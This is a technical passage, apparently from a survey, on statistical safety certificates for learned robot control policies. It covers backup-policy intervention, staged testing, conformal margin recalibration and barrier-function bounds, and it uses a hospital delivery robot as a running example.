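The hospital can also let the task policy drive until it proposes a risky action, and then hand control to the base policy. The base certificate alone does not justify this, because it covers only episodes that start in the usual way, not those in which the base policy takes over at full speed two metres from a bed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) addresses this by estimating two probabilities before each action. The first is the probability of a later violation if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. The second is the same probability if the backup policy also chooses the current action. If the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

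Suppose for the moment that the estimates are exact. Consider the probability of a violation if the backup policy took over right now. At the start it is at most ε_base on average. Each accepted action raises it by at most η, and the environment's random response leaves it unchanged on average. After T steps,

ε_task ≤ ε_base + Tη.

With ε_base = 0.009 and T = 100, η may be 0.00091. The task policy can choose actions that the base policy never takes, which α^T would rule out. But the estimates must be extremely accurate, because an error of up to 0.001 in each one can add 0.002 at every step, or 0.2 over the episode.

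Wagener and colleagues prove a related bound for the learned policy when it later runs without the backup. Whenever the backup intervenes during training, the learner receives a penalty of −1 and the episode ends, so it learns to avoid such situations. If the learned policy's total reward in this modified problem is within e of the best possible, its discounted violation probability is at most the backup policy's plus e. Discounting weights a violation at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

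Discounting makes the guarantee depend on the horizon again. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 has a weight of 0.37. For a backup risk of 0.009 and e = 0.02, the discounted bound is 0.029, which allows a violation probability of up to 0.08 within 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the same bound is vacuous. The total reward can be as high as 100 at this γ, so e = 0.02 requires a policy within 0.02 per cent of that maximum, which reinforcement learning with neural networks does not normally guarantee.

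The learned policy's performance falls short of the best policy's by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus e. If the fastest safe route triggers an intervention in 10 per cent of episodes, the learned policy may lose about 20 of the possible 100 points. Such a loss is likely when the intervention rule is too strict and blocks the fast route altogether. Wagener and colleagues suggest using the collected data to improve the rule. In their simulated robot tasks, their method produced only a small fraction as many unsafe runs during training as the methods they compared it with.

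Researchers have since looked for other signals to trigger the switch. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* cites a 2025 controller by Contreras and co-authors that combines safe fallback controllers with a test for conditions unlike those in the training data. The hospital can also treat the task policy, the switching rule and the fallback as one frozen policy and test it on complete episodes. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the accuracy of any estimate, but the hospital has to run the untested combination to get it.

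### New certificates in stages

If the episodes come from the task policy itself, the formula for a fixed policy applies directly, so the factor α^T disappears. But collecting those episodes exposes people to the policy's risk. A bound of 1 per cent requires 1,375 episodes, and a policy with a risk of 0.1 would produce about 137 violations on average over that many.

The hospital can stop the test at the first violation. The test allows no violations, so it has already failed, and stopping early cannot produce a false certificate. If the true risk is 0.1 per episode, the first violation comes after ten episodes on average. The hospital then has no certificate for the task policy and has to try a smaller change.

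If the test succeeds, the tested policy becomes the new base policy, and the hospital can change it again. If the bound is 0.01 after each stage and the hospital tolerates a risk of 0.1 during the next, the per-step probability ratio can grow by a factor of 10^(1/T) per stage. Doubling the probability of an action at every time step then takes seven stages for T = 21 and 31 for T = 100.

The stages must share β, so if the total is 10⁻⁶, seven stages need 1,569 clean episodes each, or about 11,000 in all, and 31 stages need 1,717 each, or about 53,000 in all. At 50 deliveries a day, that takes 220 days for seven stages and nearly three years for 31. If the number of stages isn't fixed in advance, the hospital can divide β as in the loop of Alamo and colleagues, and the tenth stage then needs 1,883 clean episodes.

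Another way to limit the harm is to use the task policy for only some deliveries. If the hospital picks 9 per cent of deliveries at random for the task policy and uses the base policy for the rest, the risk of a contact in a randomly chosen delivery is at most 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.009, or just under 0.1, even if the task policy always causes one. But this bound is an average over both policies, and the deliveries with the task policy have no useful bound of their own. At 50 deliveries a day in total, collecting 1,375 with the task policy would take about ten months.

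### Margins for repeated updates

Two papers by the same four researchers use conformal prediction to carry a guarantee from one policy to the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* covers path planning among people or vehicles that react to the robot, and its 2026 successor, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers*, covers errors in a learned model of the robot. In both, the policy depends on a margin r, such as the distance the robot keeps from a pedestrian's predicted path. A larger margin makes the robot more cautious, which changes how the pedestrian moves and therefore the size of the prediction errors.

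The successor paper gives a small example of how calibrating only once can fail. The system has one state x, which must stay at or above 0. The model predicts that a positive input increases x, but it actually decreases x. The calibration policy always applies a negative input, so it is always safe. The model's prediction errors recorded under this policy are large, so the new controller adopts a large margin and applies a positive input to stay safe. With the example's numbers, x falls below 0 in every run of the new controller.

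The method instead recalibrates in rounds. In each round, the user runs the current policy n times and finds a threshold q that the largest error in a run stays below with the required probability. The new margin must cover q and also any increase in the error caused by the change of policy. Let κ limit this increase per unit of change in the margin. The condition is

r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|.

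If κ is below 1 and q is below the old margin r_old, the smallest solution is (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ). In a test with simulated quadcopters, an old margin of 8 metres, a q of 1.31 metres and a κ of 0.6 gave a new margin of 3.82 metres. The margin therefore shrinks gradually, and in this test it was about 1 metre by the fifth update. If q is above the old margin, the new margin is (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ), which is larger than q.

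The guarantee has two levels, like ε and β. With confidence 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the next policy keeps the whole run safe with at least the required probability, provided that the planner or controller finds a solution with the new margin. To obtain this confidence, the user replaces the tolerated risk a in the calibration by

a − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With a = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 200, the result is 0.013, and q is the 198th smallest of the 200 recorded errors. For a tolerated risk of 0.01, the formula requires nearly 15,000 runs in each round.

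The confidence applies to one update at a time. In one test, a robot moves through a maze for 20 rounds with δ = 0.05, so the union bound on the probability of an error in at least one round is 1. Reducing this bound to 0.05 would require δ = 0.0025 in each round and at least 300 runs instead of 200.

The horizon T affects the margin through κ, which includes a bound on how far two trajectories can diverge after a policy change. According to the successor paper, this bound grows exponentially with T. A longer horizon therefore increases the margin, rather than the probability as in SPoRt, until no passable route remains or κ exceeds 1 and the formula for the new margin fails. The proof that the margins settle requires κ below one third. The quadcopter test did not meet this condition, but its margins settled anyway. The user can estimate the divergence bound from data, though this lowers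 the confidence in the guarantee.

The test with a car and a pedestrian showed that the extra margin was needed. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the predicted region in 90 per cent of each round's 1,000 runs. With recalibration but no allowance for the next change, the share fell to almost zero in the early rounds. In the maze, the recorded error stayed below the margin in 99.8 per cent of runs with the full method, 87.2 per cent with recalibration alone and 66.8 per cent after a single calibration. But all three versions avoided every collision in the maze, so that test shows more reliable margins but no gain in safety.

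### When people adapt to the new policy

The α^T bound assumes that people respond to each of the robot's actions as they did during the test. If the staff learn over several weeks that the new robot is faster and stop stepping aside, the policy ratio does not measure that change.

Under Zhu and Han's assumption for scenario programs, such reactions raise the violation probability by at most L·r when the decision moves a distance r. If the violation bound is 0.009 and the tolerated risk is 0.1, the decision can therefore move at most 0.091/L in a single change.

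The proof that repeated rounds of sampling and optimising settle on a stable decision assumes that, with perfect knowledge of each distribution, one round would multiply the distance between any two starting decisions by at most K, where K is below 1. K is small if people react weakly to the decision and the objective has a pronounced minimum. The number of scenarios must also grow with the logarithm of the round number to control the sampling error.

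The risk is still greatest in the early rounds. If K = 0.5, L = 0.5 and the first decision is one unit away from the final one, then, ignoring sampling error, successive changes can add as much as 0.75, 0.38, 0.19, 0.094 and 0.047 to the bound. The first four may therefore exceed the allowance of 0.091, so a user who knows little about how people react should keep the first steps small.

The final decision satisfies the constraint under the distribution it produces. It may not be the best such decision, because each round compares the candidates only under the current distribution. A much faster robot might also be safe once the staff got used to it, but the procedure may never try it.

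## Certificates for long and unlimited horizons

The certificates so far cover episodes of at most T steps, and certifying a longer run requires new data or a weaker bound. A barrier function instead uses how the system moves from one step to the next, giving every state a number that is low where the robot starts and high where it is unsafe. If one step can't raise this number by much on average, the robot is unlikely to become unsafe even over many steps. The drone controller described earlier imposed a similar condition on the next step only, whereas here the function certifies a whole run.

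### From expected growth to a bound

A barrier function B is never negative. It is at most η at every possible starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state. From any safe state, its expected value after one step exceeds its current value by at most c. If B meets these conditions, then

P(violation within T steps) ≤ η + cT.

To prove this, we follow B along an episode and freeze its value at the first violation. Each step raises the mean of this value by at most c, so after T steps the mean is at most η + cT. The value is at least 1 in every episode with a violation and never below 0 in any episode, so the share of episodes with a violation cannot exceed the mean. The bound holds whichever states the robot visits and however its steps are correlated, because the growth condition holds at every safe state.

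Suppose the robot drives in a lane that extends 50 centimetres either side of a centre line. At each step the steering removes a tenth of the robot's offset x from that line, and the uneven floor adds an independent random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 centimetres. Take B(x) = (x/50)². If the robot starts within 5 centimetres of the line, η is 0.01. The disturbance adds (0.5/50)² to the expected value of B and the steering only lowers it, so c is 0.0001. The bound is 2 per cent for 100 steps, 11 per cent for 1,000 and 100 per cent for 9,900, where it becomes vacuous.

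Much of this growth comes from the choice of B. The quadratic function uses only the variance of the disturbance, and c would be the same if the robot did not steer at all. If the disturbance is Gaussian, B(x) = cosh(x)/cosh(50), with x in centimetres, is also a barrier function. It gives η of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and c of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the bound stays below 10⁻¹⁶ for a million steps. But the hospital should not believe that figure, because it assumes that even disturbances far too rare to appear in any record are Gaussian, and a patient leaning on the robot would break that assumption.

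If c = 0, the bound is η for every T, so the probability that the robot is ever unsafe is also at most η. With η = 0.01, the bound is 1 per cent for 100 steps, for 9,900 steps and for an unlimited run. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which applies to any non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value.

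No useful barrier function with c = 0 exists for the lane with Gaussian disturbances. From any position, a large enough disturbance can push the robot out in one step, so it will eventually leave the lane. If no disturbance ever exceeds 2 centimetres, however, a robot at the edge of the lane ends its next step at most 47 centimetres from the line. The function that is 0 inside the lane and 1 outside then has η = 0 and c = 0, so the robot never leaves.

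### When the distribution of disturbances is unknown

Checking the growth condition means averaging B over all disturbances, which requires knowing their distribution. One substitute, sample average approximation, uses the mean over recorded disturbances plus an allowance for sampling error. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of it for comparison in which the number of samples is proportional to 1/β, so reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ takes a thousand times as many samples.

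They turn the condition on the average into a chance constraint, so the scenario approach applies and the number of samples grows only with ln(1/β). Their systems follow a known rule f, which is linear within each of several regions, plus an independent disturbance w drawn from an unknown distribution at each step. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose ε and an upper limit M ≥ 1 on the values of B, and compute the slack ν = εM/(1 − ε).
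2. Draw N independent disturbances.
3. Find the barrier function with the smallest η + cT for which B(f(x) + w) + ν ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state x and for every sampled disturbance w.
4. Compute the confidence from the binomial bound, where d is the number of parameters of B plus 2, for η and c.

The slack covers the disturbances the samples missed. With probability at least 1 − ε, the next value of B is at most B(x) + c − ν, and otherwise it is at most M. The expected next value is therefore at most B(x) + c − (1 − ε)ν + εM. With the chosen ν, the last two terms cancel and the growth condition holds.

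Mathiesen and colleagues build B from linear pieces, one for each region of the state space, which turns the search into a linear program. They tested this method on three simulated systems over T = 10 steps. The table gives the certified probability of staying safe, averaged over 100 trials. The confidence parameter β was 10⁻⁹ for the scenario method and 10⁻⁶ for the sample-average method, which used a polynomial barrier instead of linear pieces.

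| System | Pieces of B | Scenario method | Sample averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional random walk | 7 | 0.769 | 0.910 |
| Speed of a drone | 33 | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| Vehicle in a side wind | 18 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Vehicle in a side wind | 126 | 0.994 | 0 |

The paper states that its method did better on both the random walk and the drone. In its results for the random walk, however, sample averages did better, although at a lower confidence. For the vehicle, the certified safety depended mainly on the number of pieces. A function with few pieces cannot follow the shape of the risk closely, so it overstates the growth at many states.

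In a follow-up paper, *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) extend the method to non-linear dynamics. In each region, they enclose f between two linear functions and require the barrier condition to hold for every value between them. Because the constraints are linear in the disturbance, only the outermost samples affect the solution. Dropping the samples that lie between them can make the program much smaller.

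Where the paper states a horizon, its benchmarks again had 10 steps. For a pendulum modelled by a small neural network, the certified safety rose from 0.344 with 120 regions to 0.995 with 480. With one more layer in the network, 480 regions gave 0.976, because the linear enclosures were wider. For a simple car model with three state variables, 1,000 regions gave a certified safety of 0.999 in just over six minutes. On the smaller pendulum network, the method using sample averages certified a safety of 0.903 at β = 10⁻³ and ran out of memory at β = 10⁻⁴.

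These horizons are short, and the slack weakens the guarantee as the horizon grows. At the safe state where B is lowest, the next value of B can't be lower, so the condition in step 3 requires c to be at least ν. Since M is at least 1, the bound on the violation probability is at least Tε/(1 − ε), however safe the system is. With ε = 0.005, the certified probability of safety over ten steps is at most about 0.95. The 2024 paper gives this value of ε for its experiments, but certified probabilities of 0.995 over ten steps require a value at least ten times smaller.

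For the hospital's 1,000 steps and a bound of 0.1, ε must be about 0.0001 or less. A barrier function with 126 pieces in two dimensions has 378 parameters, so d is 380. At β = 10⁻⁹, the explicit sample-size formula then gives about 6.3 million disturbances, or 6,300 deliveries if every step supplies one disturbance. Testing a fixed policy on complete episodes needs only 197 clean deliveries for the same bound and confidence. However, the episode test only bounds the average over starting states, while the barrier function's bound holds for every starting state in the chosen set. The hospital can also recompute η + cT for a different T without making more deliveries.

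### Conditions that hold at nearly every state

Mathiesen and colleagues sample only the disturbance. For each sampled disturbance, the program enforces the condition at every safe state. Other methods sample the states as well, and their certificates may fail on a small part of the state space.

Both kinds appear in *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026), which trains neural networks as certificates for systems that move in continuous time. The network's output must be at most 1 at the start, be large where the system is unsafe, and fall on average until the system reaches its goal. If the output is at least 20 at every unsafe state, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/20, or 95 per cent.

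Their first method divides the state space into cells and bounds the network's output and its expected change throughout each cell. Training continues until no cell can contain a violation of the conditions, so the finished certificate holds at every state. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. In one family of test systems, a system with two variables required 607 cells and 14 seconds, while one with five required 342,208 cells and nearly 32 hours. The five-variable system was the largest the method could handle.

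The second method uses a scenario program in which each scenario is a state. Kong and colleagues first train the network as usual, then keep all its layers except the last and recompute the last layer's weights with a linear program that enforces the conditions at a million sampled states. This was needed because the original weights violated a condition at one or more sampled states in every test. Recomputing the weights took 94 seconds for a system with ten state variables. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then hold everywhere except on a set of states whose probability under the sampling distribution is at most 0.00013.

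The paper calls this exceptional set very small and states that it offers no guarantee inside it. In ten dimensions, though, a set with a small volume can be wide. If the states were sampled uniformly from a box, a smaller box spanning 41 per cent of the range of every variable would take up only 0.00013 of the volume, so the conditions could fail throughout it.

A long trajectory also has many chances to enter the exceptional set. If the states at each step followed the sampling distribution, the union bound on the probability of entering it would be 13 per cent over 1,000 steps and vacuous over 10,000. The dynamics may also steer the robot directly into this set, as with the narrow doorway that random points on the floor plan almost always miss. If the certificate fails in the doorway, its expected value may rise at every visit, and neither η + cT nor Ville's inequality applies to the run.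 The certified probability of 0.999994 for the ten-variable system is therefore conditional on the certificate also holding in the unchecked part of the state space.

Prashant and Easwaran learn barrier certificates from labelled trajectories, without a model of the environment. A neural network compresses the state into a few numbers, and each boundary is a linear function of those numbers. The method assumes that every starting state is safe, and that the region for the stricter risk level lies inside the region for the looser one. Since the labels come from trajectories of a fixed maximum length, the region describes what happens within that length. Unlike a barrier function that limits expected growth at every state, it gives no grounds for extending the horizon.

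### Safety for an unlimited time

A robot can stay safe forever only if there is a set of safe states it can remain in forever. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. A robust invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance, such as the whole lane when no disturbance exceeds 2 centimetres.

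The theorem has four assumptions. The next state is a known, continuous function of the current state and the disturbance. The safe set is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, which may be unknown. The possible disturbances form a known compact set, and every neighbourhood of every disturbance in that set has positive probability. Under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some initial state if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set.

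One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set stays there. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x. The assumptions ensure that V has a largest value m in the safe set, and m is positive by hypothesis. If V(x) = m, then m is the average of V over the possible next states, counting unsafe ones as 0. None of these values exceeds m, so the next state must also have the value m with probability 1. The states with the value m therefore form a set that the system leaves with probability 0.

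The last step is to rule out exceptional disturbances of probability zero. If one disturbance pushed the system out of this set, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too. Together these have positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. So no possible disturbance can push the system out, and the set is robustly invariant.

If the safe set contains no robust invariant set, a violation is therefore certain in the long run from every starting state, and no amount of data can support an infinite-horizon guarantee. A hospital robot that always drives among people who might step into its path probably has no such invariant set. A robot that can retreat to a closed charging bay may have one, provided the model includes the bay and nothing can hit the robot there.

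The certificate of Wu and colleagues has two parts. The first is a robust invariant set S inside the safe set, which they compute from the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances, without samples. They search for a function v that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies v(next state) ≥ γv(current state) for every safe state and disturbance, with γ between 0 and 1. If v is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 at the next step, so the states where v ≥ 0 form such a set.

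The second part certifies that the system reaches S within a limited number of steps and stays safe on the way. It uses a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and must grow by a factor γ, now above 1, at every step until the system reaches S. The scenario program requires this growth at every safe state outside S for each of N sampled disturbances. N comes from the older sample-size formula, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is the number of adjustable parameters in h.

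With confidence 1 − β, the growth condition then holds with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, from every state where h is positive. But h cannot grow forever, because it has a largest value H outside S. From a state where h is at least b, the system has to reach S within

K = ⌊log_γ(H/b)⌋ + 1

steps if the growth never fails, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K. The unlimited horizon has disappeared from the bound, and K counts only the steps before the system reaches S. States with a higher h have a smaller K and a better bound.

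In the first example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. At distance r from the centre, a disturbance w between −1 and 1 changes the distance to r·|0.5 + (0.4 + r²)w|. The worst case, w = 1, multiplies the distance by 0.9 + r², which moves the system outwards whenever r² is above 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore the inner disc with r² ≤ 0.1, which covers a tenth of the safe area. The actual disturbances had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the distance usually fell by about half at each step.

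A worst-case version of the second part could not certify any state outside the inner disc. Sampling the disturbances instead, with ε = 0.03 and β = 0.001, certified 86.9 per cent of the safe area. The bound on the probability of staying safe forever was 0.97 for states with K = 1, 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15. At a point 0.45 from the centre, it was 0.94. An earlier method by the same group certifies only a fixed number of steps T, and its bound of 0.97^T is below 0.05 at 100 steps.

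Wu and colleagues tested nine systems. The table shows how much of the safe set they certified in three of them, averaged over three runs. The last three columns give the share certified at any level, the share where the probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.5, and the share where it is at least 0.8.

| System | Robust invariant set | Worst-case method | Any level | At least 0.5 | At least 0.8 |
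|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.428 |
| Two interacting species | 0.669 | 0.786 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.889 |
| Six state variables | 0.065 | 0.065 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.191 |

The region at the 0.8 level was larger than the one from the worst-case method in all nine systems. The first part does not need to find the largest invariant set. In the two-species model, a smaller set covering only 11.6 per cent of the safe area still led to a certified region of 89.1 per cent. However, a smaller target can take more steps to reach, which lowers the bounds.

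A hospital would want a bound higher than 0.8. If K is 5, a bound of 0.99 requires ε of about 0.002. A general polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, and the implementation adds one more unknown, which makes 16 decision variables. At β = 0.001, about 23,000 sampled disturbances are then enough, compared with 1,528 at ε = 0.03.

Wu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first framework to give this kind of two-level guarantee for infinite-time safety when the distribution of disturbances is unknown. The claim is narrow, because barrier certificates based on Ville's inequality already covered unlimited horizons for known distributions. They credit the probability-one version of the theorem to a 2014 article by Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate. Xue and colleagues had already split the problem into similar parts in a 2020 paper on continuous-time systems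 with known distributions.

### A model, bounded disturbances and a search that succeeds

Testing complete episodes requires only a robot that can run and a record of its violations. The barrier methods of Mathiesen's and Wu's groups require the function that gives the next state. For a robot with a learned policy, this function has to include the policy, and in a hospital it also has to describe how people move and react. A neural network fitted to recorded motion can replace the unknown physics, as in the pendulum benchmark, but the certificate then applies to the network, and any difference from the real pendulum needs its own bound. Wu and colleagues note that other data-driven barrier methods for stochastic systems need less knowledge of the dynamics but typically require Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the dynamics and the barrier function can change between nearby states.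 If the user sets these constants too low, the guarantee fails.

The infinite-horizon theorem also depends on the set of possible disturbances, which data cannot confirm. Suppose the hospital records a million independent disturbances, all within the assumed limits. With β = 10⁻⁶, it can conclude that a disturbance outside the limits has probability at most 0.000014 per step. The union bound on the probability of meeting such a disturbance reaches 1 after about 72,000 steps, or 72 deliveries of 1,000 steps. For an unlimited run, the limits have to come from physics or from the design, such as a motor that cannot exceed a certain force or a wall that keeps trolleys out.

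The search for a certificate covers only functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials of degree 4 or functions with 126 linear pieces, so a failed search doesn't show that the robot is unsafe. Adding pieces raised the certified safety of the vehicle in a side wind, although the vehicle had not changed. More pieces or a higher degree add decision variables, which require more samples and a longer computation. Adding state variables makes the search harder still, and describing a corridor with several people in it takes far more than the six variables in the largest system that Wu's group tested.
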